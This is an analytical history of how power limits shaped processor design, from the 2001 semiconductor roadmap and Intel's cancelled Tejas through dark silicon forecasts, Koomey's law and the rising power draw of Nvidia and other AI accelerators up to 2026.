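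The industry's official plans still relied on lower voltages to limit power. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a joint plan by chip makers and their suppliers, called for a 0.6-volt supply in high-performance chips by 2010. In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed the matching transistor's threshold voltage as 0.021 volts for 2010, down from 0.19 in 2001, with 300 times as much leakage per micron of width. A transistor with such a low threshold hardly turns off. The roadmap's entries were targets for suppliers, and its editors marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet. Supply voltage fell far more slowly than planned, and in 2026 Zahner and colleagues still gave a range of 0.6 to 0.8 volts for modern chips.

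### The cancellation of Tejas

Because the voltage had stopped falling, raising the clock speed took more power than before. Intel's first 90-nanometre Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, went on sale in early 2004 and ran hot. Its planned successor, Tejas, was also a single fast processor. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and its server counterpart, Jayhawk, and moved the engineers to dual-core chips, which have two complete processors on one die. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that this brought the dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months.

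Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the decision made more business sense because Intel had found it could finish the dual-core products sooner. He said the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties in preparing the two chips for volume production. eWeek carried the same account.

The trade press suspected that heat was behind the decision. IT World Canada mentioned reports that Tejas and Jayhawk drew even more power than Prescott. R&D World linked the decision to the power consumption of high-frequency processors and the difficulty of making them in the 90-nanometre process. The Register (2004) speculated that Prescott's heat had persuaded Intel to change course. None of these articles gives a wattage for Tejas, and their evidence is hearsay or inference.

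Intel's own later statements are stronger evidence. About two weeks after the cancellation, John Markoff wrote in the New York Times that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" (quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors*, 2004). In InternetNews' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips*, an analyst noted that Intel's Paul Otellini denied any power problem at 90 nanometres but also spoke of "hitting a power wall".

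The two explanations are compatible. Kircos denied that Intel had trouble getting Tejas into production, which leaves open whether computer makers would have wanted to pay for cooling it. Gordon Haff, an analyst interviewed in InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, thought Intel could most likely have overcome its major engineering challenges with heat, but that it had come to see two cores as a workable alternative. His account seems about right, and other companies were making the same choice. Sun Microsystems had dropped its UltraSparc 5 for a multicore design a month earlier, and an IBM technology chief, Bernard Meyerson, said of the old way of making chips faster, "Classical scaling is dead", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

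Later that year Intel also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which left 3.8 gigahertz as its top speed. Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel's PC processors had started at 5 megahertz in 1979, so the clock had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, told eWeek that people inside the company called the change "the right-hand turn" (*Intels Barrett*). By December 2006, Naffziger, an engineer at Intel's rival AMD, had written in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* that the rise in frequency was over.

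Two cores used both transistors and power more efficiently than one. Pollack had observed that a single processor's performance grows only with about the square root of its logic, so doubling the logic yields about 40 percent more performance. In ACM Queue, Borkar estimated that two smaller processors in the same area could yield 70 to 80 percent more. Running two cores at a lower clock speed also limits their power use. Switching power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency when voltage is scaled in proportion, so two cores at 80 percent of the original clock speed draw 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed and together do up to 1.6 times the work. Software must divide its work between the cores to benefit, and much of the software of 2004 did not.

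### The forecasts against the chips of 2010

The table compares the forecasts with two chips released in March 2010. The Core i7-980X was Intel's top desktop processor, with six cores. The GeForce GTX 480 was Nvidia's top graphics card, and its wattage includes the memory on the card. Operation rates are peak rates for adding and multiplying 32-bit numbers.

| | Forecast for 2010 | Core i7-980X | GeForce GTX 480 |
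|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion (Gelsinger) | 1.17 billion | about 3 billion |
| Clock | 20 to 30 GHz (Gelsinger); 11.5 GHz (ITRS) | 3.33 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
| Power | 2,000 W (Borkar, if trends continued); at most 218 W (ITRS) | 130 W | 250 W |
| Operations per second | over 1 trillion (Gelsinger) | 0.16 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The first version of the transistor forecast was very accurate. But the figure Gelsinger gave in April 2002, 10 billion according to Semiconductor Engineering, was several times too high.

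Gelsinger's clock forecast was six to nine times too high for Intel's own processor. The fastest commercial chip of 2010, IBM's mainframe processor, ran at only 5.2 gigahertz. The roadmap's forecast was closer than Gelsinger's but still more than three times too high.

Throughput is harder to score. Gelsinger's trillion operations per second at 20 to 30 gigahertz work out at 33 to 50 operations per clock tick. The Core i7-980X could do 48, so it matched the parallel work the forecast implied and fell short only because its clock was slower. The result looks worse against the 2002 wording, a trillion instructions per second, because the chip's six cores each completed about four instructions per tick, or some 80 billion per second in total. The graphics card did pass a trillion operations per second, at a slower clock than the Pentium 4 of 2000, by doing 960 per tick, but only in programs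 that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. It was an extreme case of the specialised circuits Gelsinger had recommended, though hardly the general-purpose microprocessor he had in mind.

Borkar's figure of 2,000 watts, 15 times too high as a prediction, was his calculation of what would happen if designers changed nothing. In the same article he urged them to change course, and suggested a die 15 millimetres on a side that drew 100 watts. The Core i7-980X came close to this, with a die of about 240 square millimetres, or 15.5 millimetres on a side, and a power draw of 130 watts.

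He was less successful at predicting what else designers would have to give up. In forecasting a small die, he seems to have assumed that voltage would keep falling by 30 percent per generation while clock speed kept doubling, which would have meant roughly 12 gigahertz by 2010. When voltage stopped falling, limiting die size was no longer enough, and clock speeds had to stop rising too. Intel gave up on raising clock speeds before it gave up on its throughput goal. In October 2004, five months after it cancelled Tejas, *Gigascale Integration* (Borkar 2004) still listed a trillion instructions per second by 2010 as the goal.

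Few people forecast this outcome, although textbooks described its causes. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an online discussion of forecasting methods, a researcher who went through the roadmaps reported many warnings that scaling might stall between 2003 and 2005, but found nobody who predicted that it would. *Clock Rate versus IPC* (Agarwal, Hrishikesh et al., 2000) forecast that processor performance would grow more slowly, because gains in clock speed were diminishing and wires scaled poorly as transistors shrank. The New York Times published the opposite view in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002).

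The roadmap's editors did not lower their long-range growth rate for clock speed until 2007, when they cut it from 17 percent a year to 8. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment by the same researcher, the 2007 edition was also the first to name maximum power as a separate limit on frequency, and it reported that processors had settled at about 120 watts. The researcher asked Dennard whether the earlier figures had been failed predictions or ambitious targets. Dennard would not say, but remarked that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

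He had a point about transistor counts, which kept growing. In 1999, a chart of power against time showed that transistor counts, die sizes, clock speeds and affordable cooling could not all continue on their existing paths, but not which of them would change. That depended on how much buyers valued each one and on what designers could offer instead. By 2004, designers could offer a second core, which used much less power than a faster clock.

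## 2006 to 2016: a fixed power budget and transistors that cannot all run

From about 2005, chip makers held the power of a processor roughly steady and went on adding transistors. No microprocessor in the National Research Council's chart for 1985 to 2010 draws more than about 130 watts. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at around 3 to 4 gigahertz throughout the decade. AMD sold a faster desktop processor in 2013, the FX-9590, but its base clock of 4.7 gigahertz came with a TDP of 220 watts.

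Danowitz and colleagues date the stall in clock speeds from 2000, though Intel's top speed rose until 2004. They found that gates kept getting faster with each generation, but designers stopped turning all of that speed into a faster clock. At the end of the 1980s, one clock tick lasted as long as a signal takes to pass through 60 to 90 standard gates. By 2003 and 2004 designers had cut this to between 12 and 25 gates, according to the National Research Council, and then they let it rise again because very short ticks add little speed and use a lot of energy.

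Power density began to fall after 2005, but the power savings from techniques such as clock gating had stopped growing. Danowitz and colleagues called this plateau a bad sign for performance, because shrinking transistors also saved less energy than before.

In 2015 Karl Rupp extended a widely copied chart of processor trends that had ended in 2010. Core counts were rising along with transistor counts, and Intel's largest server processors had 18 cores. A single core had become only slightly faster, through "turbo" modes that raise the clock speed when the chip is below its power limit. Rupp expected no significant change in frequency or power. He was right about frequency, but in 2019 Intel introduced a server processor with two dies and a TDP of 400 watts.

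Transistor counts kept growing exponentially. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected specifications of 4,031 processors and graphics chips released since 2000. They found no break in the trend, although Intel had stopped publishing counts for its newer processors. According to market research reported by Design & Reuse (2020), growth slowed for some other products, including memory chips, partly because of power.

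### Why more cores would meet the same limit

The National Research Council's committee pointed out that at a fixed power, a processor can run faster only if each instruction takes less energy. Designers of single processors had instead increased the energy per instruction. The committee reported that, with improvements in manufacturing factored out, a Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as a 486 but drew 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. Falling voltage had offset much of this increase.

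Several simple cores can do the same work as one complex core with less energy, if the software can use them. But the committee estimated that simplification could, at best, cut energy per instruction to about a tenth of the Pentium 4's. Beyond that point, a core loses speed faster than it saves energy. The committee therefore warned that within a decade power would limit multicore chips too.

It argued that a new kind of transistor was unlikely to arrive in time. Like existing transistors, most candidates control current with an energy barrier, so leakage also limits how far their voltage can be lowered. In one comparison of exotic materials, the best gave about a twofold improvement at the same power.

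The committee also overstated the case when it called 130 watts the physical limit of air cooling. The fan-cooled GeForce GTX 480 graphics card of 2010 drew 250 watts. Its die was about twice the size of the one in Intel's Core i7-980X, so the heat had more area to escape through. Sun and colleagues found that 300-watt graphics processors appeared between 2010 and 2012. The 130-watt level is better understood as the most that makers of desktop computers and ordinary servers were willing to cool.

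### One generation under a fixed budget

Suppose a processor has 1 billion transistors, runs at 3 gigahertz and draws 100 watts, all of it for switching. The next generation fits 2 billion transistors on a die of the same size. If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only because capacitance falls, by a factor of about 1.4. Running all the new transistors at the old clock speed would take 100 × 2 / 1.4 = 143 watts.

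If the budget is still 100 watts, the designer has to give something up. The table assumes that the work done is proportional to the number of running transistors times the clock speed.

| Choice | Transistors running | Clock | Power | Work, compared with the old chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything at the old clock | 2 billion | 3 GHz | 143 W | 2 |
| Switch off 30 percent of the die | 1.4 billion | 3 GHz | 100 W | 1.4 |
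| Slow the whole die, same voltage | 2 billion | 2.1 GHz | 100 W | 1.4 |
| Slow the whole die and lower the voltage by 11 percent | 2 billion | 2.7 GHz | 100 W | 1.8 |

The last choice, lowering voltage along with frequency, is the best because switching power then falls with the cube of the frequency. Each further reduction helps less, since transistors become very slow as the voltage approaches their threshold. This choice also requires software that can use more, slower cores.

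The designer could instead use the additional billion transistors for cache, the fast memory on the die. If cache uses a tenth as much power as logic, as Gelsinger estimated, the chip draws 71 watts for its logic and 7 for the new cache. That leaves 21 watts unused, but how much the cache helps depends on how often the program would otherwise wait for data.

A chip has to leave transistors idle or slow them down only when energy per switch falls more slowly than the number of transistors rises. Under Dennard scaling, energy per switch fell faster than the transistor count rose. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's course note *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, the reduction in energy per switch later shrank to twofold per generation, so twice as many transistors could still run, but only at the old clock speed. If the reduction is only 1.4-fold, they cannot all run even at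 that speed, and the shortfall compounds. After three such generations, only about a third of the transistors could run at the original clock and voltage.

### The dark silicon forecast

Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, became the best-known forecaster of this problem. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he defined dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that has to be off at any given moment because of power constraints, though which parts are off may change. A block is off when the chip cuts its power supply, which stops both switching and leakage, whereas clock gating stops only switching.

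Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, combined three models to estimate how much of a processor would be dark:

- **Transistors.** The device model gives the clock speed, power and area of the same circuit in each generation from 45 to 8 nanometres. The researchers used two sets of assumptions, an optimistic one from the industry's roadmap (ITRS) and a more cautious one from Borkar.
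- **Cores.** The core model gives the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs. The researchers fitted curves to the best of 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nanometres, then scaled the curves to later generations.
- **Whole chips.** The multicore model calculates how fast a chip with a given number and type of cores would run 12 parallel test programs. It accounts for caches, memory bandwidth and the share of each program that can run in parallel.

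The core curves show that slower cores can do the same work with less power. At 45 nanometres, a core that scores 30 on a standard speed test needs about 18 watts and 22 square millimetres. Two cores scoring 15 each need a total of about 13 watts and 23 square millimetres. The pair uses about a quarter less power in almost the same area, but it matches the single core's speed only if the program can use both cores.

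The multicore model rests on Amdahl's law, which says how much a program gains when only part of it can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / (serial share / serial speedup + parallel share / parallel speedup)

If 5 percent of a program has to run on one core and that core gets no faster, the program can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many cores the chip has. The test programs were between 75 and 99.99 percent parallel.

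The researchers held each chip to the budget of a four-core Intel processor from 2008, which gave its cores 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, excluding the larger caches. For each program and generation, they tried 100 core designs in several arrangements. In each trial, they added cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or until more cores no longer helped enough. They counted any leftover core area as dark.

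The next table, derived from their device assumptions, shows what would happen if a manufacturer filled the same area with shrunken copies of the old cores and ran them all at the rated clock. All figures are relative to 45 nanometres.

| Generation | Clock (roadmap) | Power of a full die (roadmap) | Clock (cautious) | Power of a full die (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 nm | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
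| 22 nm | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 16 nm | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 11 nm | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 8 nm | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

At 22 nanometres such a chip would use more than twice its power budget, so more than half of it would have to be off. Slower cores reduced that share in the model. On the roadmap's assumptions, 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than 50 percent at 8. Dark silicon became dominant at 11 nanometres for conventional processors under both sets of assumptions. It was already dominant at 22 for designs resembling graphics chips, because most of the test programs could not keep so many slow cores busy.

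If performance doubled with each of the five generations, it would rise 32-fold. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast an average rise of 7.9-fold under the assumptions of the roadmap, which they considered much too optimistic, and 3.7-fold under the cautious ones.

Power explains only part of the dark area in the model. When the researchers varied the power budget from 50 to 500 watts at 8 nanometres, eight of the 12 programs never exceeded a tenfold speedup because they had run out of parallel work. Power mattered too. With the budget held at 125 watts and the parallel share raised to 99 percent, most programs still reached only about a 15-fold speedup. For ray tracing, a graphics task with abundant parallel work, the best chip had 4,864 small cores and only 8 percent of its core area was dark. The forecast of a half-dark chip therefore applies to a particular mix of programs and is of little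 use for predicting chips for graphics or AI, which were the subject of a separate, later dispute.

### What chip makers did with the transistors

Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed the forecast that future chips would have to keep a growing number of cores powered down, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues themselves did not expect anyone to make a half-dark chip, and wrote in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a revised version of their article, that smaller chips were more likely. On the roadmap's assumptions, the ideal chip at 8 nanometres had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speedup, so few buyers would pay for the other 407.

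Intel's 22-nanometre products went in both directions that the worked example suggests. The Core i7-3770K desktop processor of 2012 had four cores, like the Core i7-965, the model's baseline. Its clock was slightly faster, at 3.5 gigahertz instead of 3.2, but its die shrank from 263 to 160 square millimetres and its TDP fell from 130 to 77 watts. Intel used part of the smaller die for a graphics processor. The clock speed also supports the cautious assumptions, which implied 3.8 gigahertz at 22 nanometres, over the roadmap's, which implied 7.6.

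Intel's 18-core server processor of 2014, the Xeon E5-2699 v3, had a much larger die than the i7-965 and a TDP of 145 watts. Its base clock was 2.3 gigahertz, though a core could reach 3.6 when most of the others were idle. At the base clock, the 18 cores together completed 41 billion clock ticks per second, against 13 billion for the i7-965's four cores, on 12 percent more power. Intel had also increased the shared cache from 8 to 45 megabytes. All the cores could run at once, so none had to be "dark" in the original sense, but they could not all run at full speed. Atienza and colleagues now use the term for both inactive cores and cores that run at lower frequencies. By that wider definition, the forecast was right about the direction, but it is hard to test because almost any power-limited chip has some dark silicon.

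Larger caches were a less common response than the Xeon example suggests. Danowitz and colleagues found that after 2005 transistors took up about twice as much area as before, relative to the smallest feature a factory could make. They suspected that one reason was that cache, which packs its transistors tightly, made up a smaller share of multicore chips.

Core counts also grew more slowly than was expected early in the multicore era. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University put the growth at about 1.4-fold per generation rather than twofold, with clocks flat or rising slightly. This matches the worked example, although software limits would have had a similar effect. The computer architect Hennessy (2020) blamed Amdahl's law for the end of the "easy" multicore era.

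Specialised circuits made better use of idle transistors. A chip can contain a video decoder, an encryption unit and a graphics processor that seldom all work at once, and each does its task with far less energy than a general-purpose core. The National Research Council compared chips from similar factories and found that circuits built for one application were about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. Most of the gain comes from leaving out work that a general-purpose core does, such as storing each result and fetching it again instead of passing it straight to the next unit.

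The committee cited a proposed supercomputer for climate models that would need 2.5 megawatts with customised processors and 179 megawatts with ordinary ones from AMD. But designing a specialised chip cost $20 million to $50 million, which few markets were large enough to justify.

The largest gain from specialisation also comes only once. Lecture slides on the "accelerator wall" from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) report that almost all of the gains in chips specialised for a given application came from better transistors, and that designers struggled to improve mature designs much further.

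### Koomey's law

Improvement in the energy efficiency of whole computers slowed in the same period. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. The paper combined speeds, taken mainly from a history of computing performance by the economist William Nordhaus, with measurements of each computer's power at full load. The data run from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube machine, to the personal computers and servers of 2009.

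For personal computers alone, efficiency doubled every 1.52 years from 1975. Performance per computer doubled every 1.5 years, so on average power per computer barely changed. Processors came to draw far more power, but a computer's total power use also includes its disks, power supply and other parts. Efficiency had improved just as fast before the microprocessor. It doubled every 1.35 years during the vacuum-tube era, and the change to transistors brought a further jump.

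These gains had already begun to slow, though Koomey and colleagues expected them to continue. Koomey's *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (2015), a note on a later article he wrote with Naffziger, reported that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016) gives 2.6 years and adds that multiple cores did not restore the old pace. The slowdown cuts growth in efficiency over a decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold.

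A single trend line fitted to six decades of data could easily obscure such a change. Computers from the same year differed in efficiency by a factor of two or three. If the doubling time lengthened from 1.57 to 2.7 years in 2000, the new trend would take about six years to fall a factor of three below the old one. By 2009 the gap would have been about fivefold, but nine years of data have little effect on a line fitted to data from 1946 onward.

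The chip designer Arm's *Performance Per Watt is the New Moore’s Law* attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. The timing fits, since voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size at about that time. Graphics processors improved even more slowly, though on a different measure, with Sun and colleagues finding that peak arithmetic per watt of TDP doubled every three to four years. They also found that power per square millimetre had stayed nearly constant through most generations, and took this as a sign that Dennard scaling had largely held. But makers choose a TDP to suit the cooling, so a fixed power budget would produce the same pattern.

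Koomey and Naffziger also estimated efficiency in typical use, which includes the time a computer spends idle or asleep. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) reported that this measure improved faster than full-load efficiency from 2008 to 2016. The improvement matters for laptops and for business servers of that period, which on average came close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time, but it does little for machines that run at full load continuously.

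### How power limited the use of transistors

Comparing the two growth rates gives an estimate of how much the power limit slowed computing. If transistors per chip double every two years, they grow 32-fold in a decade. If operations per joule double every 2.6 years, a chip of constant power can do only about 14 times as much work after a decade. The estimate is rough because Koomey's figures describe whole computers, and some of the shortfall came from software that could not use more cores. Much of the 14-fold gain came from smaller transistors, which use less energy per switch.

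Manufacturers kept adding transistors between 2006 and 2016, but power limited how many could switch at once and how fast, which restricted the performance gained from each new generation. A forecaster who extrapolated transistor counts would have been roughly right about the counts but would have overestimated throughput by about a factor of two, even for programs with ample parallel work.

On the same figures, a chip could have turned all the 32-fold growth in transistors into throughput if its power had risen about 2.2-fold, from 130 watts to just under 300. Most buyers of desktop processors would not pay for that much power and cooling, but buyers of high-end graphics processors already did.

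## 2016 to 2026: AI chips go from 300 watts to more than a kilowatt

Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator in 2016, the P100, had a TDP of 300 watts, as did its 2017 successor, the V100. Soon after the H100 came out, Gwennap recalled in *It's Getting Hot In Here* that the industry once considered 300 watts the upper limit for a high-end chip. By then several kinds of chip had exceeded it. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 drew 400 to 500 watts, and the H100 drew 700. The power of a Broadcom network-switch chip had risen from about 300 watts to 450 in one generation, and Tachyum, a start-up, rated its server processor at up to 950 watts.

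The table lists Nvidia's leading accelerators, followed by one chip each from Google, AMD and Cerebras. The Cerebras chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of dies.

| Accelerator | Year | TDP (watts) | Transistors (billions) | Dies | Total die area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 300 | 15.3 | 1 | 610 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 300 | 21.1 | 1 | 815 |
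| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 400 | 54.2 | 1 | 826 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 | 80 | 1 | 814 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 208 | 2 | about 1,630 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1,100 | 208 | 2 | about 1,630 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 336 | 2 | about 1,630 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 450 | 10 | 1 | under 700 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 750 | 153 | 12 | about 2,400, in two layers |
| Cerebras WSE | 2019 | about 15,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 46,225 |

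The areas for the B200, B300 and Rubin in the table below are estimates that assume each die is the size of the H100's. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes Rubin's two dies as "reticle-limited", meaning that they are about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* gives that limit as 858 square millimetres. If the dies of all three chips were that large, their power densities would be 5 percent lower than those in the table.

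Several of these chips also come in versions with different power ratings. According to Andy Sun's comparison of Nvidia systems, a B200 has a TDP of 1,000 watts in a standard eight-GPU server and up to 1,200 watts in a GB200, which pairs two B200s with an Nvidia CPU. The B300's TDP likewise rises from 1,100 watts to 1,400.

### Rubin's rating

NVIDIA's product page for Rubin gives no TDP. In a preliminary datasheet from June 2026, NVIDIA based its performance projections for a four-GPU server on 1,800 watts per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD* relayed a report by KeyBanc analysts that NVIDIA had raised the rating from 1,800 watts to 2,300, apparently to stay well ahead of AMD's MI455X, which analysts expected to run at about 1,700 watts. NVIDIA had not confirmed the change.

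Both reported ratings may be right. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists two power settings for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, about 190 and 230 kilowatts. They differ by about 556 watts per GPU, close to the 500 watts between the two ratings. Rubin therefore probably has a power-saving setting near 1,800 watts and a faster one near 2,300.

Perhaps few Rubin chips will run at the higher setting. Nvidia plans for 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, including the power for CPUs, networks and cooling. Even the lower rack setting works out at 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, so the plan depends on the racks not all reaching their peak at once. The missing TDP also fits the way Nvidia now presents its products. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) observed that the company gave Rubin's headline figures at the conference for a 100-megawatt site.

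### More silicon and higher density

Dividing each TDP by the dies, area and transistors gives the following figures.

| Accelerator | Watts per die | Watts per cm² | Watts per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 300 | 49 | 19.6 |
| V100 | 300 | 37 | 14.2 |
| A100 | 400 | 48 | 7.4 |
| H100 | 700 | 86 | 8.8 |
| B200 | 500 | 61 | 4.8 |
| B300 | 550 | 67 | 5.3 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 900 | 110 | 5.4 |
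| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1,150 | 141 | 6.8 |
| TPU v3 | 450 | at least 64 | 45 |
| MI300X | 63 | 31 | 4.9 |
| Cerebras WSE | 15,000 | 32 | 12.5 |

The densities are somewhat too high for most of these chips, because the TDP also covers the memory in the package. The AMD figure is too low, because the MI300X has eight compute dies stacked on four larger ones, and all the heat has to leave through the footprint of the stack, about 1,480 square millimetres. The chip draws 51 watts per square centimetre of footprint.

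Since power is area times power density, the rise between any two chips splits into two factors.

| Step | Power | Die area | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | × 1.0 | × 1.3 | × 0.75 |
| V100 to H100 | × 2.3 | × 1.0 | × 2.3 |
| H100 to B200 | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.7 |
| B200 to Rubin at 1,800 W | × 1.8 | × 1.0 | × 1.8 |
| P100 to Rubin at 1,800 W | × 6.0 | × 2.7 | × 2.2 |
| P100 to Rubin at 2,300 W | × 7.7 | × 2.7 | × 2.9 |

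Over the decade, larger silicon area and higher power density contributed about equally to the rise in power per chip. At the P100's power density, Rubin would draw about 800 watts. With its own power density but only the P100's area, it would draw between 670 and 860 watts. The split depends on the starting point, though. The V100 also drew 300 watts but had a much larger die than the P100, so from the V100 to Rubin, area doubled while power density at least tripled.

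Die area and power density rose at different times. After the V100, Nvidia's dies were already close to the largest that a lithography machine could print, so all the extra power up to the H100 went into the same area. The B200 doubled the area, and its power density fell. Nvidia had put two dies on one card before, in the K10 and K80 of the early 2010s, but only a slow switch connected them. In Blackwell, the two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, and software can treat them as one processor. Rubin kept two dies per package, and density rose again.

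Power density rose to a level that some analysts had considered out of reach for a related product. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* judged that Rubin CPX, a single-die variant that Nvidia has since left off its roadmap, could not exceed about 1 watt per square millimetre (100 per square centimetre), partly because its circuit board was cramped. Rubin itself has more room and better cooling. At 2,300 watts, its dies would stay below that density only if the memory used about 670 watts, several times what the H100's memory needs.

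Power per transistor fell by three quarters between the P100 and the B200. At the P100's power per transistor, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would need about 6,600 watts. Gwennap was pessimistic about further savings from manufacturing. Chip manufacturers claimed that each new process cut power per transistor by 20 to 30 percent, but he argued that the higher resistance of narrower wires cancels most or all of that gain in a typical processor. Supply voltages had also stopped falling, so designers who wanted more speed could only use the extra transistors and leave customers to deal with the heat.

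The H100 supports his view, since it used more power per transistor than the A100 despite a newer process. The B200 fits it less well, since it used 45 percent less power per transistor than the H100 even though it was made with a refined version of the same process. Such a large drop with so little change in manufacturing suggests that power per transistor depends heavily on how hard the designer drives the transistors. In 2024 Nvidia doubled the silicon but raised power only moderately, and in 2026 it raised power again. Power per transistor has risen by 11 to 42 percent since the B200, though the chips do more arithmetic per watt.

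### Two doubling times for power

The most thorough measurement of these trends is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, published in 2026 by Del Sozzo, Fleming and two colleagues at MIT. It starts from a list of all 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025, from the Tesla C870 to the Blackwell Ultra B300. It leaves out desktop graphics cards and products that combine a GPU with a CPU, and it counts a package with two dies as one GPU.

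The researchers took the specifications from Nvidia's own documents where possible and otherwise from hardware databases. Nvidia has published less detail about Blackwell than about earlier chips, so they derived some of those figures from the specifications of eight-GPU systems. Performance is the theoretical peak at a fixed precision of 16, 32 or 64 bits per number. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and for chips without it the researchers used the 32-bit speed. From 2017 on, the performance figures include the tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step.

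They fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

value = α × e^(β × year)

The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. One calculation covers all 102 GPUs, and another covers only the best GPU of each year, chosen by average peak performance among those with a known price.

| | Doubling time, all 102 GPUs (years) | Doubling time, best GPU of each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
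| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 | about 1.5 |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 | about 2 |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Price at release | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| TDP | about 15 | 8.45 |

The 15-year doubling time in the paper's abstract therefore describes Nvidia's whole range, where TDP grew by 4.6 percent a year. For the best chip of each year, TDP grew by 8.6 percent a year, from 170.9 watts for the C870 to 1,100 for the B300. It grew more slowly across the range because an ordinary plug-in card can receive only about 300 watts. Of the 102 GPUs, 60 have TDPs between 200 and 300 watts. A small, low-power card that few customers bought also counts as much as an H100, so the 15-year figure is a poor guide to the power of a typical installed chip and an even worse guide to that of a leading one.

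Even a doubling time of 8.45 years is too long for the past decade. The leading TDP rose by 6.4 percent a year in the nine years from the C870 to the P100, and by 15.5 percent a year in the nine years from the P100 to the B300, which doubles it every 4.8 years. A single exponential averages the two periods. Extrapolating from the P100's 300 watts gives about 480 watts for 2026 with the 15-year doubling time and about 680 watts with the 8.45-year one. Rubin draws at least 1,800 watts. From the P100 to Rubin, TDP grew by 20 to 23 percent a year, about the same as or slightly faster than the 19 percent that Gunther and colleagues found for Intel's processors before 2001.

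The H100's measured peak power draw almost exactly matched its TDP. This makes it an exception to the textbook rule, which the paper also repeats, that TDP is often only about two-thirds of peak draw.

Chips from Nvidia's rivals also came to use more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chips of each year from Nvidia, AMD and Intel since 2017 and found their TDPs fairly similar, with AMD's slightly higher. AMD's MI355X of 2025 had a TDP of about 1,400 watts, 1.27 times that of the B300. Server CPUs had also risen in power by then, but less. The B300 drew 2.2 times as much as a top Intel processor and 3.1 times as much as a top workstation processor from AMD.

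### Why data-centre buyers accepted more power

Desktop buyers in 2000 refused to pay for cooling that engineers already knew how to build. Data-centre buyers had more reason to pay for cooling, mainly because their chips cost so much more. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023.

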